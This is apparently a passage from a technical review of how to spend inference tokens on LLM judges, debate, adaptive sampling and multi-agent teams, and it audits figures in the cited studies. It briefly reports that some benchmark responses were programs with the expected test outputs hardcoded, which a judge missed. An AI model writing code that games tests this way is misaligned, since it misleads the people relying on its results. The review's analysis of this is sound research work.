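### A critique of ten verdicts

In *RTLC*, Morandi (2026) measured how much an explicit critique adds to a judge's own repeated verdicts. The test, JudgeBench, has 350 pairs of GPT-4o responses, with one correct and one incorrect response in each pair. Morandi prompted the judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to explain the topic to a beginner, look for gaps in the explanation and then choose a response. The full method samples ten such verdicts, then uses a final call to critique them and decide.

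| Method | Accuracy (%) | Added (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 64.6 | |
| Structured prompt, one verdict | 74.0 | 9.4 |
| Vote among ten verdicts | 77.7 | 3.7 |
| Critique of ten verdicts | 78.6 | 0.9 |

The plain prompt allowed the judge to answer only with a letter, so it wrote about 5 tokens, compared with 480 under the structured prompt. Much of the 9.4-point gain may therefore come from reasoning before answering. In a trial on 50 pairs, the structured prompt scored 3 to 7 points higher than a simple instruction to think step by step, a difference of at most four pairs.

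The critique's 0.9 points amount to three pairs out of 350. The paper also reports that the critique and the vote disagreed on 24 pairs, and that the critique was right on 18 of them and the vote on 6. That would be a lead of 12 pairs, or 3.4 points, so the two results are inconsistent. By either count, the critique added much less than the prompt. The final call used about as many total tokens as 2.3 more verdicts, but the study didn't test a larger vote.

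The reported increase in token use is also wrong. Morandi states that the full method uses 47 times as many output tokens as the plain prompt, but the paper's own counts are about 6,500 for the full method and 5 for the plain prompt, a ratio of about 1,300.

### When a second judge adds information

Several judges can vote on a verdict, but their errors correlate, as solvers' errors do. Kohli's nine models, worth about two independent votes, were all wrong together on 5.1% of items. Adding judges hardly increases the number of independent votes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 judges were worth only 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes on three language-inference tasks. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 16 votes on the outcome of website experiments were worth 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes. Different judges agreed with one another three to four times as strongly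 as with the real outcomes.

Most of these panels grade text or label sentences instead of choosing a solver's answer, but the same calculation applies. *RoPoLL* (2026) measured correlations between judges' scores of 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on a third. At those correlations, even an unlimited panel would be equivalent to about 2.0 and 1.4 independent votes, respectively. In the paper's tests, gains flattened at around three judges.

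A strong judge can also make the others unnecessary. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a jury of five frontier models scored 84.4 on a test of finding flawed steps in solutions. A jury of only two of them scored 84.7, because GPT-5.4 determined the verdict in both juries. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median score of three or four judges was not significantly more accurate than the best single judge on any of seven datasets.

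*Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) gives a practical test for whether to add a judge. The test uses examples whose correct verdicts are known and measures how well the current panel predicts them. A new judge is a "copy" if adding its verdicts doesn't improve the prediction, a "complement" if they improve it overall, and a "specialist" if they help only on one type of example. A judge's label depends on which judges are already on the panel. A second prompt for the same model may be a copy, and a judge that is weak alone may be a complement.

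On LLMBar, which tests whether a judge can pick the response that better follows instructions, all seven judges together scored 66.9% and the best single judge scored 68.2%. Calling only the judges useful for each type of example scored 73.3% with an average of 3.5 calls. Adding four exact copies of one judge to a jury weighted by each judge's estimated reliability raised the number of calls from 7 to 11 and the squared prediction error from 0.206 to 0.286. The method that calls only useful judges ignored the copies.

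Large panels were sometimes worth the extra calls. On judging solutions to MATH-500 problems, combining all five judges gave an error of 0.054, compared with 0.068 for the selective method, which used 1.7 calls.

In *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare each pair of responses several times, with ties allowed. Going from 4 votes to 12 increased the error of majority voting on six of eight tasks. When they instead used labeled examples to learn how to turn the counts of wins, losses and ties into a verdict, the extra votes reduced error on all eight.

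### Openings and rebuttals before a judge

A judge may also read an argument before deciding. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, had a stronger model solve a problem and another copy of it, the critic, agree or disagree with the solution and explain why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the full debate, both sides also wrote rebuttals. The scores below average F1 for correct and incorrect solutions:

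| Task and models (debater / judge) | Solution only | With critic's opening | With rebuttals too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 71.9 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic, Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 62.1 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Math, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 64.1 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Math, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 75.0 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Math, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 62.5 | 57.5 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 66.1 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
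| Code, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 78.9 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 75.2 | 73.9 |

Rebuttals raised the score in four rows and lowered it in the other four, so on average their extra tokens did not improve the score. The critic's opening raised the score by 7 to 19 points in four rows and made little difference in the rest. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge could check the critic's reasoning.

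Even then, the judges seem mostly to have followed the critic. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Someone who can afford the stronger model might do as well by using its verdict directly. Elasky and colleagues are interested in a different problem, where a weak judge must supervise a stronger model. A commenter objected that a critic free to agree isn't an opponent, so the experiment provides little evidence about debates in which each side must defend a position.

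### When judging pays

Judging is a good use of tokens when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. In *Adaptive Reasoning Executor* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a 3-billion-parameter model answered first, and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted or rejected the answer, solving the question itself only after a rejection. On GSM8K and high-school science questions, this cut the cost per 100 questions from $1.70 to $0.50 and lowered accuracy from 95.5% to 93.2%. On AIME, there was no saving because Gemini rejected all the small model's answers, including the few correct ones, and solved every problem itself.

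A tool or outside evidence gives the judge information that the solver's samples lack. Morandi examined the 75 pairs that the critique got wrong. In about a quarter of them, one response was a program with the expected test outputs written into it. The judge missed this in all ten verdicts because it only read the code. Running the program on new inputs could have revealed it. In Zhu, Xie and Rao's coding test, running hidden tests cost a tenth as much as a model call. Adding a model judge only where useful raised accuracy to 99.0%, compared with 96.2% for the whole panel. For factual claims, *JuryProbe* (2026) checks a panel's risky approvals against evidence, since judges without sources may all accept the same false claim. Evidence is less of an advantage if the baseline has it too, as in the comparison between the Tribunal, with its auditor, and a vote.

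The third case where a judge helps is when the correct answer is in the minority. With the 8B model and a limit of 4,000 tokens, BOSS beat self-consistency by 1.5 points on GSM8K but by 3.8 on GPQA, where the right answer is more often outvoted. Singhi and colleagues also found the largest benefit on hard problems, a relative gain of up to 30%. The judge needs to see the reasoning, though, and in Tran and Kiela's ensemble it did not.

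A developer can check for this case before paying for a judge by sampling several answers to a few hundred questions with known answers. If the correct answer is outvoted on only 2% of the questions, even a perfect judge can raise accuracy by at most two percentage points. If the correct answer is missing from the samples on 20%, the tokens are better spent generating more or better solutions.

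## Experiments that move tokens to where they help

A vote with a fixed number of samples uses roughly as many tokens on a question the model always gets right as on one where its answers are split. Several recent experiments change the model little or not at all and move tokens from easy questions to those with split answers, or from solutions that are going wrong to ones that finish. These experiments are the most direct test of whether accuracy depends on how many tokens are used or on how they are allocated.

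How tokens are used can matter more than how many are used. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 with its thinking mode off. A single answer with a limit of 2,048 tokens scored 68.4% and used 585 tokens on average. A vote over five answers, each limited to 512 tokens, scored 57.0% and used 1,970 tokens. The vote probably did worse because the limit cut off so many solutions. In a separate run at 512 tokens, only 43% of answers finished. With a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer, the five-answer vote scored 76.6%.

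### When to stop sampling

Adaptive-Consistency (Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023) draws samples one at a time and stops once the leading answer is unlikely to be overtaken. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) describes the stopping rule. Let v₁ and v₂ be the number of votes for the leading answer and the runner-up, and let θ be the leader's unknown true share of the votes for these two answers. The rule starts by treating every value of θ as equally likely, so after the votes θ has the distribution Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1). Sampling stops when the probability that θ is above one half passes a threshold, or when the number of samples reaches a maximum.

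Here is an invented run on the treasure-chest problem, with a threshold of 95% and a maximum of 40 samples:

| Sample | Answer | Votes for 595 | Votes for runner-up | Probability that 595 stays ahead (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 595 | 1 | 0 | 75.0 |
| 2 | 560 | 1 | 1 | 50.0 |
| 3 | 595 | 2 | 1 | 68.8 |
| 4 | 595 | 3 | 1 | 81.3 |
| 5 | 595 | 4 | 1 | 89.1 |
| 6 | 225 | 4 | 1 | 89.1 |
| 7 | 595 | 5 | 1 | 93.8 |
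| 8 | 595 | 6 | 1 | 96.5 |

The run stops after eight samples and skips the other 32. The sixth sample doesn't affect the probability, because the calculation includes only the top two answers. If the first four samples agree, the probability is 96.9% and sampling stops. If the runner-up has one vote, the leader needs six for sampling to stop, and if the runner-up has two, the leader needs eight. If the votes stay even, the probability stays near 50% and sampling continues to all 40.

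The rule saves tokens but does little for accuracy. Four samples that agree on a wrong answer end the run as quickly as four correct ones, though the full vote would probably have returned the same wrong answer. When the top answers are almost equally likely, the chance of stopping on the wrong one can exceed 5%, because each new sample is another chance for an answer that is ahead by luck to cross the threshold.

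### Cutting paths short

Adaptive-Consistency lets every sample finish, even one that has gone astray and will run for tens of thousands of tokens. Funnel of Thoughts, the method of Park and colleagues, starts 32 paths at once and ends the least promising early. At each of several fixed checkpoints, a program does two things:

1. It records the answer of every path that has already given one, and ends that path.
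2. In the remaining paths, it counts hesitation words such as "wait", "actually" and "perhaps". It keeps a fixed share of the paths, those with the fewest such words per 1,000 characters, and discards the rest.

The paths that remain after the last checkpoint run to the end, and a vote then combines their answers with those already recorded. On average, about 20 of the 32 paths contribute an answer to the vote.

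Wrong paths contained 6.1 hesitation words per 1,000 characters, and correct ones contained 3.5. Hesitation words only weakly predict whether a single path is correct (a correlation of −0.30), so the program must also discard some correct paths. But over 3,600 combinations of model and problem, the pruned vote corrected 12 of the full vote's errors and introduced only 8. One of the corrections was on the problem where the wrong answer, 2, had outvoted the correct answer, 9.

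Park and colleagues ran Adaptive-Consistency on the same samples, along with Slim-SC, which discards paths whose reasoning resembles another path's:

| Method | AIME accuracy (%) | Compute saved (%) | Accuracy on easier problems (%) | Compute saved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 paths | 75.0 | | 96.5 | |
| Adaptive-Consistency | 75.2 | 45 | 96.6 | 66 |
| Slim-SC | 70.3 | 64 | 96.1 | 48 |
| Funnel of Thoughts | 75.0 | 57 | 96.6 | 42 |

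Adaptive-Consistency saves the most tokens on easy problems, where samples soon agree, while Funnel of Thoughts saves the most on hard ones, which have more long, failing paths to cut. Slim-SC lowers accuracy on AIME by almost five points, perhaps because the similar paths it removes are often correct.

These savings count only attention, the part of the computation that relates each token to earlier ones. Attention computation grows with the square of a path's length, so the measure favors methods that cut the ends off long paths. Funnel of Thoughts saved 28.8% when the rest of the model's computation was included. Adaptive-Consistency skips whole samples, so it probably saves more tokens, even on AIME, but it takes longer because each sample has to finish before the next can start. Funnel of Thoughts cut running time by 37.6% on a live server.

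### Choosing better from fewer samples

Another way to save samples is to get more information out of each one. Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, replaced the majority vote with a small trained ranking model called RISC. It scores each candidate answer on five features:

- the length of the answer
- its number of votes relative to the leader's
- how close its meaning is to the average of all the answers
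- how far the least relevant step in its reasoning strays from the rest
- how many intermediate steps its paths have in common

On PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure subjects, Llama 3.1 8B was more accurate using RISC with 18 samples than using a vote with 99. RISC also beat the vote on HotpotQA when the supporting documents were left out, but on MATH-500 it was about as accurate as the other methods.

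One PopQA question asks who wrote the novel *Intensity*. Stephen King received 47 votes, and the correct answer, Dean Koontz, received 42. King's name was also closer in meaning to the average answer, so neither the vote count nor this closeness would have selected Koontz on its own.

RISC's improvement over a vote is smaller than its 82% saving in samples suggests, because once a vote has stopped improving, a slightly better way to choose can match it with far fewer samples. RISC also needs training questions with known answers, which a vote does not.

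The same paper describes ReASC, which accepts the first answer if the model's confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise, it keeps sampling under a stopping rule like Adaptive-Consistency's, but gives more weight to confident answers. RISC was more accurate than ReASC on both sets of factual questions.

### Making samples differ without roles

A higher temperature often changes the wording of a solution more than its reasoning. Saparkhan and colleagues get more variety by having the model write one solution in prose and another as a program that a computer runs. For the treasure chest, the program would set rubies to 175 − 35 and emeralds to twice that, and the computer would do the arithmetic. Prose solutions tend to contain arithmetic errors, while programs tend to contain wrong formulas, such as dividing when the problem requires a remainder.

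If the two answers match, sampling stops. If not, the model keeps alternating until a prose answer matches a program's answer, Adaptive-Consistency's rule is satisfied, or it has drawn 40 samples. The team tested five models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1, on five sets of questions about mathematics, finance and tables. Two samples were enough for 78.6% of questions. Overall, the method used about four samples per question, 9.3 times fewer than a full vote.

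On separate training questions, stopping at a match between formats was "safe" 99.1% to 99.9% of the time. "Safe" includes wrong answers that the full vote would also have got wrong, so this isn't an accuracy rate.

Part of the saving comes from a looser stopping rule. At a 95% threshold, Adaptive-Consistency needs at least four matching answers, while this method needs two. Two prose answers also often match. In Liu's GSM8K experiment, the first two calls to Qwen3-14B were both right on 89% of problems. Testing the effect of mixing formats therefore requires a comparison with a method that stops after two matching prose answers. Mixing formats works only for questions that a program can answer.

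*Do We Truly Need So Many Samples?* (Chen, Xun and colleagues, 2026) varies the model instead, using a method called ModelSwitch. With two models and a budget of 16 samples, ModelSwitch first draws eight from the stronger model and returns their answer if all eight agree. Otherwise, it draws eight from the other model and takes a weighted vote over all 16, giving more weight to the model that is more consistent and to the one with the better record.

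In an unweighted vote, stopping after eight matching answers loses nothing, because eight votes from the second model could at most tie. Stopping early therefore saves samples, and any gain in accuracy comes from the second model and the weights.

With GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, ModelSwitch used 34% fewer samples than its budget allowed, averaged over six tests. It scored 79.7% on MathBench, a mathematics test, compared with 75.3% for a vote over 16 samples from Gemini alone and 72.7% for the same vote with GPT-4o mini alone. Adaptive-Consistency needed a similar number of samples but was less accurate overall.

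Chen and colleagues then added Claude 3 Haiku and compared ModelSwitch with methods in which models read one another's answers, all with a budget of 15 samples. On MMLU-Pro, ModelSwitch scored 63.2%, mixture-of-agents with the same three models scored 52.6%, and debate among copies of GPT-4o mini scored 47.6%. One sample from the best model scored 53%. Mixture-of-agents had done well on this test in Wunderlich's experiments with a single 70B model, so its success does not carry over to every set of models. ModelSwitch had the advantage of using information about which models usually perform better.

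### Debating only when an answer looks doubtful

Debate can also be used selectively. In iMAD (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026), a single agent writes a solution, argues for an alternative and states its confidence in each. A program extracts 41 features from the text, such as hedging words and sentence complexity, and a small classifier uses them to decide whether to start a three-agent debate. The team trained the classifier on two datasets and tested it on others.

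Yoa and colleagues measure confidence using the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. In their system, LASE, a leader answers alone, and the process ends if its confidence is high enough. Otherwise, an adversary challenges the answer and the leader revises it. A supporter and then an expert follow only while the leader's confidence remains too low.

The table gives results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, with total tokens per question in brackets. The vote uses five samples in the iMAD rows and seven in the LASE rows.

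| Test and method | Single call (%) | Vote (%) | Debate on every question (%) | Selective method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam, iMAD | 76.6 (653) | 77.3 (3,482) | 81.9 (4,034) | 82.0 (1,300) |
| MMLU, iMAD | 86.8 (764) | 88.2 (3,772) | 89.5 (3,348) | 89.2 (1,010) |
| GSM8K, iMAD | 71.3 (618) | 74.5 (3,622) | 76.4 (3,446) | 84.8 (1,025) |
| MATH-500, LASE | 80.0 (700) | 86.4 (5,200) | 74.8 (11,800) | 87.2 (1,100) |
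| GSM-Symbolic, LASE | 88.4 (400) | 91.2 (2,600) | 88.6 (5,600) | 93.4 (400) |

Both methods match or nearly match the best alternative with less than a third of its tokens. On the medical exam, for example, debating every question corrected 11.9% of the answers and turned 6.6% from right to wrong. iMAD debated only 13.5% of the questions, which corrected 7.1% of all answers and turned 1.7% from right to wrong.

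The comparison with voting is weaker. Fan and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0 by default, and if they also did so for the five-sample vote, the five samples would have been nearly identical.

iMAD's largest gain, on GSM8K, also needs caution. A single call scored only 71.3%, although Yoa and colleagues measured 88.4% with the same model on GSM-Symbolic, a variant of the same test. The debates may therefore have repaired errors that a better prompt would have avoided. The token count looks too low as well. iMAD debated 21.9% of these questions, which at the average price of a debate would add about 750 tokens to the first call's 618, for a total well above the reported 1,025.

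On MATH-500, LASE answered four more of the 500 questions correctly than the vote did. In a test with nearly equal token budgets, Yoa and colleagues took a vote over five LASE runs. This scored 88.0% with 5,400 tokens, while the plain seven-sample vote scored 86.4% with 5,200.

LASE's assigned roles may contribute little to its efficiency, since most of the token savings come from accepting confident first answers. An experiment could measure what the adversary, supporter and expert add by replacing them with more samples from the same prompt whenever the leader's confidence is low. The main experiments did not compare LASE or iMAD with adaptive sampling.

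### Where debate is safe but not useful

In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) asked whether disagreement among three samples can show which questions need a debate. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B on 300 MuSiQue questions. Every method could generate up to 960 tokens per question. The debate had two agents, three rounds and a moderator, for seven calls in all.

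No method was best for both models. Llama scored 40.3% with voting and 43.7% with debate, while Ministral scored 49.0% with voting and 47.0% with debate. Each method answered some questions correctly that the other missed. Always choosing the right method for each question would have raised accuracy to 56.0% for Llama and 58.0% for Ministral.

This is how debate changed the vote's answers, by how much the three samples agreed:

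| Model | Three samples | Questions | Corrected by debate | Spoiled by debate | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | All agree | 127 | 17 | 18 | −1 |
| Llama | Two agree | 99 | 14 | 17 | −3 |
| Llama | All differ | 74 | 16 | 2 | +14 |
| Ministral | All agree | 98 | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| Ministral | Two agree | 109 | 8 | 16 | −8 |
| Ministral | All differ | 93 | 14 | 9 | +5 |

Debate gave a net benefit only when all three samples differed. Using debate only on those questions scored 45.0% with Llama and 50.7% with Ministral, 1.3 and 1.7 points above the better fixed method. Neither gain is statistically significant. A perfect choice between voting and debate would have gained much more: the rule achieved 11% of that possible gain with Llama and 19% with Ministral.

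Hu and colleagues conclude that disagreement among samples shows where debate is safe, not where it is useful. Their counts suggest that debate was safe there mainly because the vote was seldom right, so there were few correct answers for debate to overturn. When Ministral's samples all differed, the vote was right on only about 18 of the 93 questions, and debate made nine of those answers wrong. Disagreement also did not show which errors debate could fix, since debate corrected 28% of Llama's wrong answers when the samples were unanimous and 26% when they all differed.

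The rule therefore missed most of the useful debates. For Llama, 31 of the 47 corrections, or 66%, came on questions where at least two samples agreed. Only 17 of these were unanimous wrong votes, although the abstract describes all 31 that way. Classifiers that also used the length of the question and its context did no better than the simple rule, though 300 questions may be too few to train them.

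The team also tried a test that took one more call per question on the 127 questions with unanimous Llama votes. They asked the model for a reason its answer might be wrong, then asked it to change or keep the answer. It changed all 127, including the 66 that were right, so its decision didn't help identify which questions needed a debate. The model may change its answer after any challenge, or asking for an objection first may have pushed it toward a change. Asking for a reason the answer might be right could distinguish these explanations, but the team didn't try it. The result doesn't rule out iMAD's approach, which relies on the wording of a critique rather than the model's decision to change its answer.

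Always choosing the right method is also too high a target, because both methods sample at random. A second vote would be right on some questions that the first got wrong. Some of the "useful" debates may have succeeded by the same luck, which no signal could predict, and repeating the vote would show how many did.

Every call had to read about 2,000 tokens of source material, which adds to the rule's cost. At the prices in the paper, 10,000 Llama questions cost $13 with voting and $32 with debate. Voting on all of them and debating a quarter costs about $21. The paper gives $16, apparently because it leaves out part of the debates' input. The study didn't compare the rule with spending the same $21 on voting alone, which would buy nearly five votes per question.

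### Saving tokens for the answer

Reasoning is of little use if it leaves no tokens for the answer. Nie and colleagues call the resulting loss a coupling tax, because the reasoning and the answer share one limit. On GSM8K with a limit of 512 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 93.1% with thinking off and 56.9% with thinking on. In thinking mode, 37.4% of responses ended before the limit, and 99.0% of those were right. Of the rest, 31.8% were right:

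0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%

The questions the model finishes early are probably easier, so more tokens would not necessarily bring the others to 99%. At a limit of 2,048 tokens, thinking caught up on GSM8K but was still 13.6 points behind on the harder MATH-500.

The team's remedy, IRIS, first has the model answer with thinking off. If that attempt reaches its limit, the model thinks for up to 4,096 tokens. If the thinking is also cut off, the model gets the question and the unfinished reasoning in a separate call, with thinking off, and writes an answer. The comparison system, Town, lacks this last call and instead uses a program to search the unfinished reasoning for an answer.

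Thinking was cut off on 64 of the first 200 MATH-500 problems. On those 64, IRIS generated 8% more tokens than Town and scored 68.8%, compared with Town's 37.5%. IRIS alone was right on 22 problems and Town alone on 2, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance. Nie and colleagues argue that how the model uses its last tokens matters more than how many there are.

The cause is less certain, because the answering call changes the mode, the prompt and the context at once. Town also never asks the model to stop and give its best answer, and that instruction alone might close much of the gap. One control on GSM8K was supposed to reserve half of a 512-token limit for the answer. Its accuracy and token use were identical to those of an ordinary run, which suggests the reservation had no effect.

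The 108% also excludes the 4,096 reasoning tokens that the answering call takes as input. Including them would bring IRIS to about twice Town's total on these problems. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, IRIS would cost about 26% more than Town.

Results for all 500 problems put the gain in proportion:

| Method | Tokens generated | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, thinking off | 684 | 68.6 |
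| One answer, thinking on | 2,567 | 71.0 |
| Town | 2,565 | 71.8 |
| IRIS | 2,401 | 74.0 |
| IRIS with a longer answering step | 2,645 | 78.8 |
| Vote of five, thinking off | 2,685 | 76.6 |
| Vote of five, then the longer IRIS if fewer than three agree | 3,499 | 83.6 |

The ordinary version of IRIS beat Town by 2.2 points here, compared with 12.2 points when thinking was limited to 2,048 tokens. The benefit of a separate answering call shrinks as more of the reasoning finishes. Very short reasoning can lower accuracy. On GSM8K, an answering call given 256 tokens of unfinished thinking scored 67.6%, while the model scored 87.0% with thinking off.

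The last row is the best example of moving tokens to where they help. On the 415 problems where at least three of the five samples agreed, the vote scored 88.9% and the longer IRIS 83.1%. On the other 85, the vote scored 16.5% and IRIS 57.6%. Keeping the vote for the first group and using IRIS for the second scored seven points higher than the vote alone, with 30% more generated tokens. This rule needs no answer key, and a threshold chosen on 100 of the problems gave similar results on the other 400. The study didn't test a larger vote with the same number of tokens, which would have had six or seven samples.

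### Adaptive sampling as a baseline

These experiments cut the samples in a vote by between a third and nine-tenths, with little or no loss of accuracy and without assigning roles. A role pipeline that matches the accuracy of a vote with a fixed number of samples, using half the tokens, may therefore save no more than a stopping rule would.

Suppose a pipeline matches the accuracy of a ten-sample vote and uses as many tokens as five samples. If Adaptive-Consistency stops after four samples on the 80% of questions where they agree, and uses all ten on the rest, it averages 5.2 samples, which almost eliminates the pipeline's advantage. But adaptive sampling may not be cheaper than a very short pipeline. In the earlier price example, a solver, a critic and a judge cost 4.8 cents, while Adaptive-Consistency's minimum of four samples costs 5.4 cents.

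The pipeline should also be allowed to stop early. A solver's confident answer may not need a critic, just as four matching samples don't need a fifth. A fair test would compare two adaptive systems with the same average token use, each with stopping thresholds chosen on separate questions. When BOSS and Adaptive-Consistency used about the same number of tokens, BOSS's judge gave it no advantage. The comparison should also include running time, since drawing samples one at a time is slow. Drawing the first four together and then checking for agreement is faster and keeps most of the token savings.

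Adaptive sampling uses the fewest tokens when the samples agree, even if they agree on a wrong answer. Assigned roles have the clearest chance to help with these shared errors, but a critic would have to review every unanimous answer to find them, which adds a model call even when the answer is right.

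## Evidence from agents that use tools

Most experiments on debate, roles and judges give the model a closed question and everything it may use to answer it. An agent with tools searches, reads files or runs programs, then uses the results to decide what to do next, often over dozens of steps. Besides offering a second opinion, a second agent can search elsewhere and bring back new facts, or start with an empty context after the first agent's has filled up. In theory, several agents can do better than one under these conditions, so the results on closed questions may not carry over to agents with tools.

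Studies of agents that use tools have realistic tasks and report realistic costs. However, few control the budget, and a team of agents often differs from the single agent it is compared with in prompts, models, context and token use at once.

### Anthropic's research system

In June 2025, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described a lead agent that divides a research question among subagents, which search in parallel. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. This is presumably a relative gain, since a gain of 90.2 percentage points would mean the single agent scored below 10%. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system succeeded by dividing the work among subagents, while the single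 agent failed after slow, sequential searches.

The team probably used many more tokens than the single agent. According to figures from the same post in Slashdot's *Anthropic Deploys Multiple Claude Agents for 'Research' Tool*, agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many as chats. A team would therefore use nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, so the 90.2% gain combines the effect of teamwork with that of a larger token budget.

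Anthropic attributes the success of multi-agent systems mainly to their using enough tokens. This is close to the claim that the gains come from extra tokens, but it allows that a single agent may be unable to use as many. The evidence comes from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, where token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%.

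A correlation like this can appear even when some of the extra tokens don't help. If five systems use 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 million tokens and score 10%, 30%, 50%, 50% and 50%, token use explains 78% of the variance in their scores, even though going from 3 to 5 million tokens adds nothing. Success can also increase token use, because an agent that finds a promising lead keeps reading, while one that finds nothing may give up. The correlation also doesn't show whether a team would do better than a single agent with the same number of tokens. Other changes may improve scores more than extra tokens do. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* reports that a better model brought a larger gain than doubling the token budget.

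### Coding agents that use more tokens without doing better

In coding, high token use is often associated with failure. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from GitHub. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code and 3,500 times as many as a single-round code reasoning question. Most were input tokens, because the agent rereads its whole history at every step. Input made up most of the cost even with caching.

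When a model attempted the same issue several times, the run with the most tokens used about twice as many as the run with the fewest, on average. Accuracy rose slightly from the run with the fewest tokens to the run with the second fewest, then leveled off. In the high-token runs, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files.

Comparing runs on the same issue controls for difficulty, but the comparison is still observational. A run that goes wrong tends to last longer, so high token use may be a result of failure rather than its cause. Researchers would have to set different token limits in advance to find out what extra tokens add.

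The agents were also slow to abandon issues they could not solve. All eight models solved the same 230 issues and failed on the same 100. GPT-5 used less than half a million more tokens on the failures than on the successes, while Kimi K2 used about two million more. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) cites SWE-Effi, a study in which failed runs used about ten times as much compute as successful ones. A rule that ended hopeless runs early could save many of these tokens without a second agent, and so could better tools. Restricting OpenAI's Codex agent to one tool that executes code cut its cost on SWE-bench by 19.9%, because the agent could combine several actions in one call.

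### Which tasks gain from a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In an independent team, agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without a vote. A centralized team has a coordinator that assigns work and checks the results. In a decentralized team, agents debate as equals, and a hybrid team combines a coordinator with messages between agents. These are average success rates, with "about" marking those calculated from rounded percentage changes:

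| Task | Single agent (%) | Independent team (%) | Centralized team (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | about 55 | 63.1 |
| Web browsing | 31.8 | about 21 | 31.9 |
| Workplace tasks | 62.9 | about 56 | 62.1 |
| Software issues (SWE-bench) | 52.2 | 44.4 | 50.6 |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8 | 17.0 | 28.2 |

Decentralized teams did best on web browsing (34.7%) and workplace tasks (66.4%). The average relative change from using a team, across all the teams and benchmarks, was −0.3%.

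The financial questions divide naturally among agents. One can read the news about a merger while another reads the regulatory filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. Crafting tasks don't divide this way. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the blocks into place and crafts the wall. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The first two jobs were redundant because the lookup is instantaneous and every agent can see the inventory.

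Even in finance, the independent team, whose agents exchanged no messages, achieved about 70% of the centralized team's gain. Parallel searching therefore seems to have mattered more than coordination. Combining several reports may also have covered more of the points the graders were looking for.

It is unclear whether the single agent and the teams had equal budgets. Kim and colleagues state in one place that they matched the total number of iterations and in another that they matched reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial. They also report that teams had an overhead of 58% to 515%, which they describe as 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's token budget. Those percentages match the increase in turns, from 7.2 for the single agent to between 11.4 and 44.3 for the teams, so they may measure turns rather than tokens. But they also report that the single agent had 3.1 times as many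 successes per 1,000 tokens as the centralized team. Since the two had almost identical overall success rates (46.6% and 46.3%), this is possible only if the team used about three times as many tokens.

If the teams did use more tokens, their losses are stronger evidence against them, and their gain in finance is weaker evidence for them. If the budgets were equal, some of the losses may have come from splitting a small budget too thinly, as happened to the role pipelines in Tran and Kiela's tests.

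Kim and colleagues propose that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The support for this threshold is weaker than they suggest. When they allowed for having only six benchmarks, they still found that tasks on which a single agent does well are also easier for teams, but the statistical term for a ceiling on the benefit of more agents was no longer significant. The workplace tasks also don't fit the threshold, since the decentralized team improved on a single agent that already scored 62.9%. The small losses on SWE-bench could be due to chance, because each combination of model and team attempted only 20 issues.

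### Splitting a task where few facts have to cross

A team of agents can sometimes use fewer tokens than a single agent. An agent rereads its history at each step, so the number of tokens it rereads grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Suppose a task takes 40 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens. A single agent rereads 780,000 tokens in total. Two agents that do 20 steps each reread 190,000 apiece, or 380,000 together. If the second agent needs one of the first agent's results at every step, that adds 20,000 tokens, for a total of 400,000. If it needs all 20 results at every step, the total is 780,000, the same as for the single agent.

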